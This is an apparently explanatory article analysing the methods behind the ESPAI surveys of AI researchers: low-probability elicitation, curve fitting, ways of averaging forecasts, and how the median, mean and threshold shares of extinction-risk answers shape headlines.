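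In the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, readers disagreed about whether the odds format or the examples mattered more. One expected the effect to persist with very few examples, because odds bring low probabilities to mind. Another suspected that the examples mattered more, and proposed two tests. In one, people would see the rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003% for lightning. In the other, they would answer in odds after seeing only fairly common events, such as a 1-in-6 roll of a die. Together with the two versions the institute had already used, these tests would come close to separating the effects.

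A later follow-up suggests that the examples affect people's answers. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, described it in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). When the researchers removed the rarest events from the list, several participants chose the lowest probability that remained. Karger thinks these people may be very poor at judging small probabilities, or may just want to say that the risk is as low as anything on the list. In either case, the 1 in 15 million figure partly reflects which events the researchers chose to show. The follow-up doesn't show how much asking for odds would lower the answers without any examples.

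The original 5% is no more reliable. Karger mentions an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was optimistic about AI and put the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 15%. Someone who gives 15% as an optimistic estimate isn't using percentages the way a risk analyst would.

### Whether researchers' 5% could mean something tiny

ESPAI also collects its extinction estimates as percentages, and the median is 5% on most versions of the question. If AI researchers behaved like the graduates, that figure would be a poor measure of how much risk they have in mind. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Katja Grace responds to this worry with several arguments.

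Grace argues that a respondent who means 0.0001%, but feels obliged to enter a whole number, would put 0% or 1% rather than 5%. The XPT follow-up is evidence against this. The median graduate entered 5%, and the same group later gave a median of 1 in 15 million, so rounding to the nearest whole number does not explain the 5%.

Her argument from the higher answers is stronger. Many researchers gave 10%, 50% or more, and it would be odd if they had all meant minuscule numbers, or if many believed in risks above 10% while almost nobody believed in a risk near 5%. The high answers also set a minimum for the average. In 2023, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. If they meant those answers literally, the average is at least 3.8% even if everyone else meant zero. The high answers don't set a similar minimum for the median, which depends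 on what people near the middle meant.

Grace also expects that if seeing a few examples of rare events permanently changed people's minds, researchers who had thought longer about AI risk would give lower numbers, because they would already have come across such comparisons. Respondents who had given the social impacts of advanced AI "a lot" or "a great deal" of thought instead reported similar or somewhat higher risks. This counts against the idea that 5% is only a beginner's mistake. But people who worry about AI are more likely to spend time thinking about it, and someone can read about AI for years without comparing its risks with those of lightning strikes. Only an experiment that showed the examples to a random subset of respondents could separate these possibilities.

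Grace argues that even if researchers gave much lower answers after seeing the examples, those answers wouldn't necessarily be more reliable. The later follow-up with the public supports this, because some participants readily picked the lowest number on the list.

An employee of the institute, commenting on its announcement in a personal capacity, expected the effect to be weaker among the tournament's own forecasters, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more fluent with probabilities. The commenter who had raised the issue agreed, but said a much weaker effect could still be enormous. A thousandfold drop would be far smaller than the one among the graduates, yet it would turn a 5% risk into 1 in 20,000.

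In September 2024, Karger said that the institute had not yet tried the odds version on experts or superforecasters. After the 2023 results appeared in a journal in October 2025, Grace wrote that she knew of only one observation of the effect.

*Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* listed better ways of eliciting low-probability forecasts among the institute's research priorities. Karger described a large experiment, led by the forecasting researcher Pavel Atanasov, in which people estimate probabilities that researchers can check against known rates, such as the chance that lightning or a falling fridge will kill someone. The researchers can then compare the accuracy of different question formats. In early data from a few hundred people, some formats produced more accurate answers than others, though Karger warned that this might not hold up.

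Such tests need events with a range of probabilities. If every event is rare, any format that lowers estimates will look accurate, including one that would also make people underestimate a true risk of 5%. Atanasov's experiment includes events of middling probability as well as rare ones, so it can detect a format that lowers every answer.

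## Fitting curves and averaging them across experts

Grace and colleagues turned the answers into a headline date by fitting a smooth curve to each respondent's three points and then averaging the curves. Their fitting method has a clear flaw, but it matters very little. Their averaging method is reasonable, but other reasonable methods move parts of the combined curve by decades or even centuries.

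### Fitting a curve to three points

An analyst who wants the results of only one question in one format can skip the fitting, and Adamczewski thinks the raw answers may then be better to report. Most comparisons, though, need a full curve. A curve lets the analyst pool the two formats and compare survey rounds, since "within 10 years" meant 2032 in one round and 2033 in the next. It also lets the analyst combine HLMI with FAOL, whose fixed-years questions end at 40 and 50 years respectively.

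Grace and colleagues used the gamma distribution, a common choice for waiting times. If t is the number of years after the survey, the probability density is

f(t) = tᵏ⁻¹ exp(−t/θ) / (Γ(k) θᵏ)

The chance that the milestone has arrived by a given year is the area under this density up to that year. The parameter θ stretches or compresses the curve along the time axis, and k changes its shape. With k = 1, the chance of arrival in the next year stays the same until the milestone arrives. A larger k gives a slow start and then a steeper rise. The denominator only scales the total probability to 100%.

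The curve has two parameters, so it can match two of a respondent's points but usually not all three. The median HLMI answers of 5, 20 and 50 years happen to lie very close to a gamma curve with k = 1.5, which gives 4.9, 20 and 53 years. The median FAOL answers of 40, 70 and 100 years don't fit as well. A gamma curve always has a longer tail on the late side, so its 10% and 90% dates can't be equally far from its 50% date. A curve with k = 8 that reaches 50% in year 70 gives 8% at year 40 and 85% at year 100, instead of 10% and 90%.

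The team chose k and θ for each respondent to minimize the sum of (p − q)² over the three points, where p is the respondent's probability for a given year and q is the fitted curve's probability for that year.

Adamczewski gives an example in which the fitted curve badly distorted a respondent's answer, turning a 90% chance within 150 years into a 99.98% chance. In odds, that is a change from 9:1 to roughly 7,000:1. Under the squared-error rule, it counts as a miss of ten percentage points, no worse than turning 50% into 60%.

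He argues that log loss is the right measure for this job:

−[p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)]

This is smallest when q equals p, and it rises steeply if q gets very close to 0 or 1 but p is not. When p is 90%, moving q from 90% to 99.98% raises it about 26 times as much as moving q from 50% to 60% does when p is 50%.

In the examples Adamczewski plots, the worst squared-error curves pass through two of the respondent's points and miss the third, always the 10% or 90% point, by a wide margin. He informally estimates that squared-error fitting produces extremely poor fits for more than 15% of answers.

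Log loss avoids the worst misses, but a gamma curve still can't pass through three arbitrary points. So Adamczewski also used "flexible" curves of his own design, which match all three points exactly and stay smooth between them. The method is proprietary, but he published the fitted curves so that others can check the analysis. He also tried Weibull and generalized gamma distributions with both fitting rules.

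None of this made much difference to the combined curve. Adamczewski points out that most of the gamma fits were acceptable, but says he doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small. Averaging probably explains much of it, since an error of ten percentage points in one curve shifts the average of 1,714 curves by only about 0.006 points. Even if 15% of respondents' curves had ten-point errors in the same direction, the average would move by only 1.5 points. Squared error is a poor test of whether a curve represents someone's beliefs, but it does limit errors in percentage points, which are what affect a mean of probabilities. The same fits would distort an average based on odds much more.

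### Averaging probabilities or averaging dates

Imagine everyone's curves on one chart, with years along the bottom and probability up the side. An analyst can pick a year and average the heights of the curves, or pick a probability and average the years in which the curves reach it. Taylor and Meng (2023), in *Angular Combining of Forecasts of Probability Distributions*, call these vertical and horizontal averaging. Let Fᵢ(t) be expert i's probability that the milestone has arrived by year t, and let Tᵢ(p) be the year in which that expert's curve reaches probability p. For n experts, the averages are:

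- Vertical: F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n
- Horizontal: T(p) = [T₁(p) + T₂(p) + … + Tₙ(p)] / n

Suppose one expert's forecast centres on 2040 and another's on 2070. Both forecasts are bell-shaped with a standard deviation of ten years, so each expert gives about a two-thirds chance to the twenty years around their central date. Averaging the probabilities gives a forecast with two humps, one near each expert's date, and a standard deviation of 18 years. Averaging the dates gives a single hump centred on 2055, with a standard deviation of ten years.

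Both methods give a mean date of 2055. But averaging the dates gives a forecast as confident as either expert's own, even though the experts disagree by 30 years, and its most likely year is one that neither of them thinks especially likely. Averaging the probabilities gives a more uncertain forecast that reflects their disagreement. *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl et al., 2013) shows that the two methods always produce the same mean and that averaging quantiles (here, dates) always produces the narrower forecast.

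For ESPAI the decision is easy, because a mean of dates is useless. The mean answer for an even chance of FAOL was about 784,000 years. Roughly 390 people gave dates, so three answers of "never", each recorded as 100 million years, would account for nearly all of that figure. If the team had recorded "never" as one million years, the mean would have been a small fraction of that. In the 2022 round, the team recorded "never" as the latest year any other respondent gave, so mean dates from the two rounds would not be comparable.

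Averaging probabilities avoids the problem. Grace and colleagues report that their results did not depend on the number they chose for "never".

### Mean, median and geometric mean of odds

The analyst still has to decide how to combine the probabilities for each year. Besides the mean and the median, there is the geometric mean of odds, which many forecasting researchers favour. It starts by converting each probability p into odds, o = p / (1 − p), and then takes the nth root of their product:

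g = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

The combined probability is g / (1 + g), where g is the geometric mean of the experts' odds. This is equivalent to averaging the logarithms of the odds, so Neyman (2024) calls it logarithmic pooling in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*. Averaging the probabilities themselves is called linear pooling.

Suppose five experts put the chance of a milestone by some year at 1%, 2%, 5%, 60% and 95%. An analyst could correctly publish 5%, 33% or 17%, depending on the averaging method. The median is 5%, and the mean is about 33%. The third figure comes from converting the probabilities to odds (0.0101, 0.0204, 0.0526, 1.5 and 19) and taking their geometric mean, which is 0.199. Converting that back to a probability gives 0.199 / 1.199, or about 17%.

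Changing one answer at a time shows what each average responds to.

| Answers | Median | Geometric mean of odds | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 2%, 5%, 60%, 95% | 5% | 17% | 33% |
| 0.01%, 2%, 5%, 60%, 95% | 5% | 7% | 32% |
| 1%, 2%, 20%, 60%, 95% | 20% | 21% | 36% |
| 0%, 2%, 5%, 60%, 95% | 5% | 0% | 32% |

When the lowest answer falls from 1% to 0.01%, the mean barely changes, because the drop is less than one percentage point. But the odds fall about a hundredfold, so the geometric mean of odds falls by more than half. The median stays the same because it depends only on the middle answer. Analysts who want something between the mean and the median can use a trimmed mean, which leaves out the most extreme answers before averaging. Dropping the highest and lowest of the original five answers gives a trimmed mean of 22%.

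Unlike the mean, the median gives the same curve whether the analyst works with probabilities or dates. To see why, take an odd number of experts whose curves rise continuously, with no flat stretches. Let T be the median of the years in which their curves reach 50%. More than half of the experts reach 50% in year T or earlier, so they give a probability of at least 50% for year T. More than half reach it in year T or later, so they give at most 50%. The median probability for year T is therefore exactly 50%. The same argument works for any other probability.

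Adamczewski thought this was probably a theorem but had not found a proof. Hora and colleagues (2013) had already proved it under certain conditions in *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions*. With an even number of experts, taking the midpoint of the two middle values can produce small discrepancies.

The geometric mean of odds fails on ESPAI's data for a different reason from the mean of dates. A single answer of 0% makes the mean zero, a single answer of 100% makes it infinite, and if the data contain both, it is undefined. Such answers are common. The median probability of FAOL within ten years was 0%, and more than a quarter of respondents gave a 100% chance that AI could do a retail salesperson's job by 2073. Many of the fitted curves also come so close to 0% or 100% that a computer rounds them to those values.

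An analyst can make the calculation work by capping the answers, which statisticians call winsorizing. A cap of 1%, for example, replaces answers below 1% with 1% and answers above 99% with 99%. But the result depends on the cap. For the five answers in the last row of the table, a cap of 1% gives a geometric mean of 17%, a cap of 0.1% gives 11% and a cap of 0.01% gives 7%.

Adamczewski rejected capping as a way to produce a headline number because it is so subjective, but he used it to understand the ordinary mean. For both HLMI and FAOL, the mean of probabilities roughly matches a geometric mean of odds with a cap of about 10%. The same is true for the five invented experts, where a 10% cap gives 31%, close to their mean of 33%. He considers such a cap extreme. The fixed-probabilities format asks respondents for their 10% and 90% dates, and it would be odd to ask about probabilities considered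 too extreme to trust.

### What the reanalysis changed

Adamczewski chose the median of probabilities over the mean, the other remaining option. He used the flexible curves and merged the answers about HLMI and FAOL, giving each question equal weight. The table compares his curve with the results of the original method, which he ran separately for each question.

| Combined curve | 20% year | 50% year | 80% year |
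|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI: gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL: gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL merged: flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His code reproduces the published 2047 for HLMI but gives 2110 for FAOL, where Grace and colleagues published 2116. The difference is minor, because the FAOL curve is so shallow there that six years correspond to at most three percentage points. The cause may also be hard to trace, because the original analysis ran in notebooks whose steps someone had to run by hand, in an order nobody had written down.

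The new curve differs from the old ones in several ways, so the table alone can't show the effect of each change. The type of fitted curve hardly matters, which leaves the merging and the use of the median as possible explanations for the difference.

Merging the HLMI and FAOL mean curves with equal weights gives a probability halfway between the two in any year. In 2110 the HLMI curve is at 80% and the FAOL curve is at 50%, so the merged curve would be at 65%. Rough interpolation between the published points suggests that the merged curve would reach 20% in about 2036 and 50% some time in the 2070s.

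| Merged HLMI and FAOL | 20% year | 50% year | 80% year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean (estimated) | About 2036 | 2070s | After 2110 |
| Median (Adamczewski) | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Merging the two questions therefore accounts for nearly all of the move from 2047 to 2073. Using the median instead of the mean hardly changes the 50% year, but it makes the 20% year about 12 years later and the 80% year earlier. Adamczewski's separate analysis of each question also supports this, since he notes that the median and the flexible curves give 50% years very similar to the published ones.

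Far more people answered the HLMI question than the FAOL question, so before merging them Adamczewski resampled the FAOL answers to make the two groups count equally. If every answer had counted once, HLMI answers would have made up 69% of the total, and by the same rough interpolation the merged mean curve would have reached 50% about ten years sooner. Equal weights make sense if the two questions are different wordings of one question, since the number of people who saw each wording has no bearing on when machines will match human workers. If the questions describe different events, the merged curve doesn't estimate the date of either one.

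### Why the median curve starts later and finishes earlier

Adamczewski compared the mean and median curves for six milestones: HLMI, FAOL and the jobs of truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. In all six, the median curve began below the mean curve and later crossed above it.

This happens because most respondents give low probabilities for early years and probabilities close to 100% for late years. For early years, a minority who give high probabilities raise the mean but leave the median low. For late years, a minority who remain close to zero pull the mean below the median. The five experts whose answers illustrated the basic statistics show the same crossing. For year 10, their mean probability was 15% and their median was 5%. For year 40, their mean was 50% and their median was 60%.

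For FAOL, the doubtful minority is large enough that the mean curve doesn't reach 80% until 2843. This part of the curve is entirely extrapolated for the half of the sample who gave probabilities. We can therefore learn little from the year 2843 except that a substantial minority of respondents gave low probabilities or very distant dates.

The median leaves out that minority, as well as the minority who expect full automation soon, so the median curve is steeper and suggests more certainty. It takes 55 years to climb from 20% to 80%, compared with 79 years for the HLMI mean curve and 792 for FAOL. In an extreme case where 51% of experts were certain that a milestone would arrive in 2040 and 49% were certain that it never would, the median curve would jump from 0% to 100% in 2040, while the mean curve would rise to 51% and stay there.

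Adamczewski rates his own decisions by how much they matter and how confident he is that they improve on the earlier analysis.

| Decision | Impact | Confidence that it is an improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Show the range of responses | High | Very high |
| Merge HLMI and FAOL | High | Moderate |
| Use the median | High | Very low |
| Use flexible curves | Minimal | High |

AI Impacts wrote in *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* that the new report "introduces several improvements over the earlier analysis". Adamczewski is more cautious about the median. He calls the mean of probabilities "a reasonable option" and says he prefers the median only because it gives the same result in both directions. That property is convenient, but it doesn't make the forecast more likely to be right. The narrower range, 2048 to 2103 instead of 2031 to 2110, is not evidence that researchers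 are surer than the original paper suggested.

### The narrow band around the curve

The charts in the paper on the 2023 survey show each mean curve inside a narrow band, which is a 95% confidence interval for the mean. The team calculated it with a bootstrap, which means drawing many random samples from the actual respondents, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the mean curve each time. The band shows how much the average might have differed if other researchers from the same pool had happened to respond. Readers can easily mistake it for the range of expert opinion.

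In the fixed-years format, the middle 70% of respondents gave between a 4% and a 75% chance of HLMI within 20 years, which suggests a standard deviation of about 34 percentage points. Dividing that by the square root of the sample size, 1,714, gives a standard error of about 0.8 points. By this rough calculation, the band would extend only about 1.6 points either side of the mean. With ten times as many respondents, it would shrink to about a third of that width, while the range from 4% to 75% would stay much the same.

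The confidence band narrowed between 2022 and 2023, which Grace and colleagues attribute in a caption to the larger sample, not to converging views. They also drew randomly selected individual curves behind the average to give a sense of the disagreement. Adamczewski thinks the confidence band is secondary in such a large survey, and that a few dozen sample curves convey the range only informally. He replaces both with a shaded area containing the middle half of all individual curves.

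Even the middle half of the curves varies widely. For 2048, when the merged median is 20%, the middle half runs from 1% to 60%, with a quarter of the curves below that range and a quarter above it. For 2103, when the median is 80%, the middle half runs from 25% to 100%. Adamczewski shows only this half because an area containing 95% of the curves would cover almost the entire chart.

Some of this spread comes from the questionnaire. The merged data include answers about tasks and about occupations, in both answer formats, and each of those differences affects the answers. The shaded area therefore overstates how much researchers would disagree if they had all answered the same question. Even so, the range from 4% to 75% came from people who answered one question in one format.

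### What each method assumes about the experts

The best way to average depends on why the experts disagree. *Average probabilities, not log odds* describes someone who hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another and has no idea which to trust. If exactly one expert is right, and each is equally likely to be right, the chance is half of 1% plus half of 10%, or 5.5%, which is the mean of the probabilities. The geometric mean of odds would give 3.2%, which is too low under these assumptions.

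The geometric mean makes more sense when each expert knows something the others don't. Neyman's example is a monster that may be under one of three beds. Suppose one expert looks under the first bed, another looks under the second, and neither sees a monster. Each then gives the bed they checked a 0.04% chance and splits the rest equally between the other two. Averaging the probabilities gives the third bed only a 49.98% chance, although the experts have together nearly ruled out the other beds. The geometric method gives it about 95%, because it gives more weight to very low probabilities.

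ESPAI is closer to the case of the two rival experts. A researcher who gives full automation a 0% chance within twenty years does not have decisive evidence that the others lack. The researchers have read much of the same literature and mostly differ in how they interpret it. The public's estimates of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the form of the questionnaire changed, so a very low answer may not be a considered judgement. The geometric mean gives such answers great influence, which is hard to justify unless respondents mean them literally.

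The geometric mean also has a theoretical advantage called external Bayesianity. If experts agree on how strongly new evidence bears on each possibility, updating their forecasts and then pooling them gives the same result as pooling them first and then updating, which is generally not true of an arithmetic mean with fixed weights.

Elkin and Pettigrew (2024), in *Opinion Pooling*, doubt that this property is always desirable. They imagine two equally qualified people, Daniel and Fang, betting on a horse called Sugar. Daniel thinks Sugar probably won yesterday's race, and Fang thinks Sugar probably lost. When they learn that Sugar won, Daniel has the better record and arguably deserves more weight in the next forecast. If Daniel had given yesterday's win a 90% chance and Fang 10%, equal weights would have to change to 90% for Daniel and 10% for Fang to keep the mean consistent. On this view,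 weights should change with the evidence, so it is not a flaw that the mean lacks this property when its weights are fixed.

Elkin and Pettigrew also show that the geometric method depends on how the analyst divides up the possibilities. In their example, two people agree that there is a 50% chance of no rain but disagree about whether any rain will be heavy or light. Geometric pooling leaves the chance of no rain at 50% if the options are "rain" and "no rain", but pushes it above 50% if rain is split into heavy and light. Similarly, geometrically pooling the odds that HLMI arrives before or after each year can give a different curve from pooling the probabilities that it arrives in each separate year, whereas the ordinary mean gives the same curve both ways.

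Statisticians have also tested whether averaging probabilities or averaging quantiles works better, with conflicting results. If every expert is well calibrated, so that events they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time, averaging their probabilities produces a forecast that is too wide, which favours averaging quantiles. Lichtendahl and colleagues found that averaging quantiles did better on professional economists' forecasts of US growth and inflation. *Forecast combinations (2022)*, a review of fifty years of research, describes later work by Busetti that also favours averaging quantiles when individual forecasts have large biases.

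But experts are often overconfident, and averaging quantiles then produces a forecast that is too narrow. Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, examined 49 studies in which experts gave probability distributions. At the 5% level, statistical tests rejected the averaged quantiles as inaccurate in 28 of the studies and the averaged probabilities in only two. Taylor and Meng report that studies of electricity prices have favoured each method at different times, and that a study of wave heights found little difference. They propose averaging at an angle between vertical and horizontal, and choosing the angle from past data. That works for quantities that forecasters predict repeatedly, such as electricity prices, but HLMI can arrive only once, so there are no past outcomes to use for choosing the angle.

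Cooke's studies are probably the closer match to ESPAI, because they use expert judgement, whereas the economists forecast familiar quantities and received regular feedback. Cooke's studies are evidence against averaging dates and a reason for caution about the median, which also narrows the forecast. Hora and colleagues show that the median is better calibrated than the mean of probabilities when the experts are independent and individually well calibrated. Nobody has shown that ESPAI's respondents meet either condition. They share much of their information, and their median date for an even chance of HLMI was 2043 in one format and 2063 in the other.

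The median is suited to describing what a typical respondent thinks, but the mean is the safer basis for a forecast because it still reflects the minority who expect machines to match human workers very soon and the minority who think this may never happen. Someone planning for an early arrival of HLMI has reason to consider the respondents whose early forecasts bring the mean curve to 20% by 2031.

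## Three summaries of the same answers about extinction risk

The answers to ESPAI's risk questions need no curve-fitting, but the choice of summary still changes the headline. In 2023, researchers estimated how likely advanced AI was to have an extremely bad long-run effect on humanity, such as extinction. The median answer was 5%, the mean was 9%, and 38% of respondents gave at least 10%. A journalist could accurately report any of these figures, but each would give readers a quite different impression.

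### The four questions

AI Impacts has asked one of its risk questions in every published round since 2016. Respondents are asked to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad and extremely bad. The only explanation of "extremely bad" is "e.g. human extinction".

Some respondents might have used "extremely bad" for disasters well short of extinction. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, describes adding two more explicit questions for this reason. Both concern "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The general question is how likely future AI advances are to cause this, and the control question is how likely it is to result from people's inability to control advanced AI. The 2023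 round added a version of the general question with a 100-year limit. Everyone gets the long-run question and one of the other three, chosen at random.

| Question | Year | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run outcome "extremely bad" | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment (general) | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% | Under half |
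| | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, from inability to control AI | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% | At least half |
| | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| The same as the general question, within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

The two entries without exact shares follow from the medians. If the median is 10%, for example, at least half the answers must be 10% or higher.

Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so the control question should not get higher answers than the general one, but it did in both years. In 2022, AI Impacts suggested that this could be noise or the representativeness heuristic, which leads people to judge a specific story more likely than a vague one that includes it. Noise was a reasonable explanation then, when the two groups had 149 and 162 people. In the larger 2023 samples, the means differ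 by 3.2 percentage points, and a gap that size would arise by chance less than once in a hundred surveys, so the heuristic now looks like the better explanation.

### One set of answers, six headlines

All of these figures come from the long-run question in 2023, as Grace and colleagues report it.

| Possible headline | Figure |
|---|---|
| The middle researcher's chance of an extremely bad outcome | 5% |
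| The average chance | 9% |
| Researchers who gave at least a 5% chance | 58% |
| Researchers who gave at least a 10% chance | 38% |
| Researchers who gave at least a 25% chance | About 10% |
| Researchers who thought good outcomes likelier than bad ones | 68% |

The last row is consistent with the others. Nearly half of the people who thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and 64% of all respondents gave some probability to both extremes.

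People easily confuse these statistics. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) warns that "median 5%" does not mean that 5% of researchers expect an extremely bad outcome. IFLScience called the 5% on the general question the "mean" prediction, although the mean was 16.2%. The threshold share is also easy to misread, because the text of the 2023 paper refers to people who gave "greater than" a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment, while its chart is labeled "10% or higher". Many people answer exactly 10%, so the two phrases would give noticeably different shares.

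### Why the median stays at 5%

People asked for a small percentage tend to write 1, 5, 10 or 20, and rarely 6 or 7. On the long-run question in 2023, 57.8% of respondents gave at least 5% and 37.8% gave at least 10%. So 20% gave at least 5% but less than 10%, and nearly all of them probably wrote exactly 5%. These respondents run from about the 42nd percentile to the 62nd when answers are ordered from lowest to highest. The median falls within this group, so it is 5%, and it would stay at 5% even if many respondents changed their answers.

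In 2022 the median was also 5%, but 48% of respondents gave at least 10%. If about a dozen more of the 559 respondents had answered 10% instead of 5%, the headline median would have doubled to 10%. By 2023 the share giving at least 10% had fallen by ten points, but the median was still 5%.

In 2023, 47% of respondents gave at least 10% on the general extinction question and 51% did on the control question. Because one share is just under half and the other just over, the medians are 5% and 10%. The means, 16.2% and 19.4%, better show how much the answers differed. Comparisons between groups need the same caution. On the extinction questions, respondents who took their first degree in Asia had a median of 10%, compared with 5% for those from Europe and North America. That could reflect a large difference in opinion or a few people near the middle choosing the next round number up.

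The spread of the answers also suggests that respondents favored round numbers. In both 2022 and 2023, the interquartile range (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles) was 19 points for the general question and 29 points for the control question. Those widths fit quartiles of 1% and 20% for the general question, and 1% and 30% for the control question. The 2023 samples were several times larger and came from more venues, so exact matches between the years would be surprising if people used the whole scale.

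AI Impacts uses this stability to defend the 5% figure against the objection that unconcerned people dropped out. Suppose the least worried 5% of respondents left before the end, and the least worried 5% of those who remained skipped their extinction question. The true medians would then be the answers now at the 47.5th percentile for the long-run question and the 45th for the extinction questions, which are both still 5%. This answers the objection well. But if the median can stay at 5% with that many people missing, it can also stay there when opinion really changes, so an unchanged 5% is weak evidence that researchers' views have stayed the same.

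### What the mean adds

In 2016, 3% of respondents to the long-run question gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 50% or more. In 2022, according to AI Impacts, 9% did. The median answer was still 5%.

High answers also explain most of the fall in the mean from 14% to 9% between 2022 and 2023. If the only change had been a tenth of respondents answering 5% instead of 10%, enough to account for the drop in the threshold share, the mean would have fallen by only half a point. But the highest answers fell too. In 2022 the most worried 9% all gave at least 50%, while in 2023 an answer of about 25% was enough to be in the most worried tenth.

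For decisions about expected harm, the mean is usually the relevant figure. Suppose a policymaker has no reason to trust one respondent more than another. If respondent i gives the catastrophe a probability of pᵢ, and the harm would be H, the expected harm averaged across n respondents is

(p₁H + p₂H + … + pₙH) / n = p̄H

where p̄ is the mean probability. On the general question in 2023, p̄ is 16.2%, more than three times the median. A precaution that removed a tenth of the risk would therefore be worth more than three times as much to someone who used the mean. The median would still be 5% if everyone in the top quarter had answered 90%, although the average expected harm would be far greater.

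Means can also be added across outcomes. In the 2022 survey, each respondent's answers for the five long-run outcomes had to total 100%. The medians were 10%, 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%, which total only 60%, while the means were 24%, 26%, 18%, 17% and 14%, which total 100% apart from rounding. AI Impacts could therefore add the means for the two bad outcomes (17% and 14%) and report that, on average, researchers gave a 31% chance that AI would make the world markedly worse. Adding the medians would give 15%, but the sum of two medians isn't generally the median of the summed answers.

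The drawback of the mean is that a few people have a lot of influence on it. The 9% who gave at least 50% in 2022 contributed at least 4.5 of the 14 percentage points in the mean. Some may have thought hard about the question, while others may have written 50% because they had no idea. Either way, one answer of 50% adds as much to the mean as ten answers of 5%. Doubts about whether people use percentages carefully therefore matter more for the mean than for the median.

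### Whether researchers became less worried

The fall in the mean from 2022 to 2023 is too large to be an accident of sampling in groups of 559 and 2,704, and it may mean that researchers had become less worried. But the extinction questions don't show the same fall. The mean rose slightly on the general question, from 15.7% to 16.2%, and dropped slightly on the control question, from 20.5% to 19.4%.

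The 2022 samples for these questions were small, so the comparison is rough. Based on the published standard deviations, the change on the general question could plausibly be anywhere from a 3-point fall to a 4-point rise, so a 5-point fall is unlikely. The control question is less informative because its range runs from a fall of nearly 6 points to a rise of about 3.

Something specific to the long-run question may therefore have changed, possibly the order of the questions. According to AI Impacts, half of the 2023 respondents answered new questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction. Having already reported such concerns, people may have assigned more probability to moderately bad outcomes and less to extreme ones. This is a guess, but anyone could compare the two halves using the public data. The wider set of venues could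 also explain the change, although Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the two original conferences had opinions very similar to everyone else's.

### What a threshold share can settle

Threshold shares help show whether a view is fringe. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people took his post for a communications blunder or fear marketing. Double-digit estimates were already common among researchers in ESPAI's 2023 survey, where 41% gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or disempowerment within a century. Hubinger's claim was stronger because it covered a much shorter period and only extinction, and the survey doesn't show how many researchers shared his view.

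The main weakness of reporting the share of researchers at or above a threshold is that the result depends on the choice of threshold. On the long-run question, a majority of researchers gave a probability of at least 5%, a large minority gave at least 10%, and about one in ten gave at least 25%. Anyone reporting one of these shares should ideally report another as well.

Comparing a threshold share with the median can also catch mistakes. An appendix table in the 2023 paper lists 71% as the share of respondents who had thought a lot about AI's social impacts and gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, out of all those who had thought a lot. The next table lists the same group's median as 5%. The two figures can't both be right, because at most half of a group can give answers above its median. The 71% is probably the error. Together with the 34% reported for people who had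 thought little, it would account for nearly everyone in the sample who gave 10% or more, leaving almost nobody who had thought a moderate amount.

### "Half of AI researchers"

The best-known threshold claim is that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction. It comes from the control question in the 2022 survey. AI Impacts contacted about 4,271 researchers, 738 responded, and 162 of them answered this question. Their median was 10%, so at least half gave 10% or more.

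The claim spread widely in early 2023. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who run the Center for Humane Technology, used it in a talk called *The A.I. Dilemma*. They repeated it that March in a New York Times essay written with the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The essay kept the words about disempowerment but cited more than 700 researchers, the size of the whole survey.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell checked the claim and was not convinced. *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* (2023) calls it a factoid, an invented or assumed statement presented as fact. The article summarizes the claim as "Half of AI researchers believe AI will kill us", which is much stronger than what the survey found, because someone who sees a 10% chance of a disaster sees a 90% chance that it won't happen.

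A common complaint was that only 162 people answered, fewer than 4% of those AI Impacts contacted. In a sample that small, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about eight points either way. However, the count was low mostly because the survey assigned questions at random. In the same survey, the long-run question had 559 answers and a result of 48%. In 2023 the control question went to about four times as many people, and 51% gave at least 10%. The small sample was a fair reason for doubt in early 2023, but the later result largely removes that doubt. A larger sample alone does not show whether the people who responded resemble those who didn't.

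The choice of question is a better reason to qualify the claim. "Half" comes from the wording that produced the highest figure, 51% in 2023. The other three versions produced 47%, 41% and 38%. A fair summary would be "between 38% and 51%, depending on the question", which is close to the one in the paper's abstract. It would also need to mention disempowerment, because no version covered extinction alone.

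### Objections to the wording

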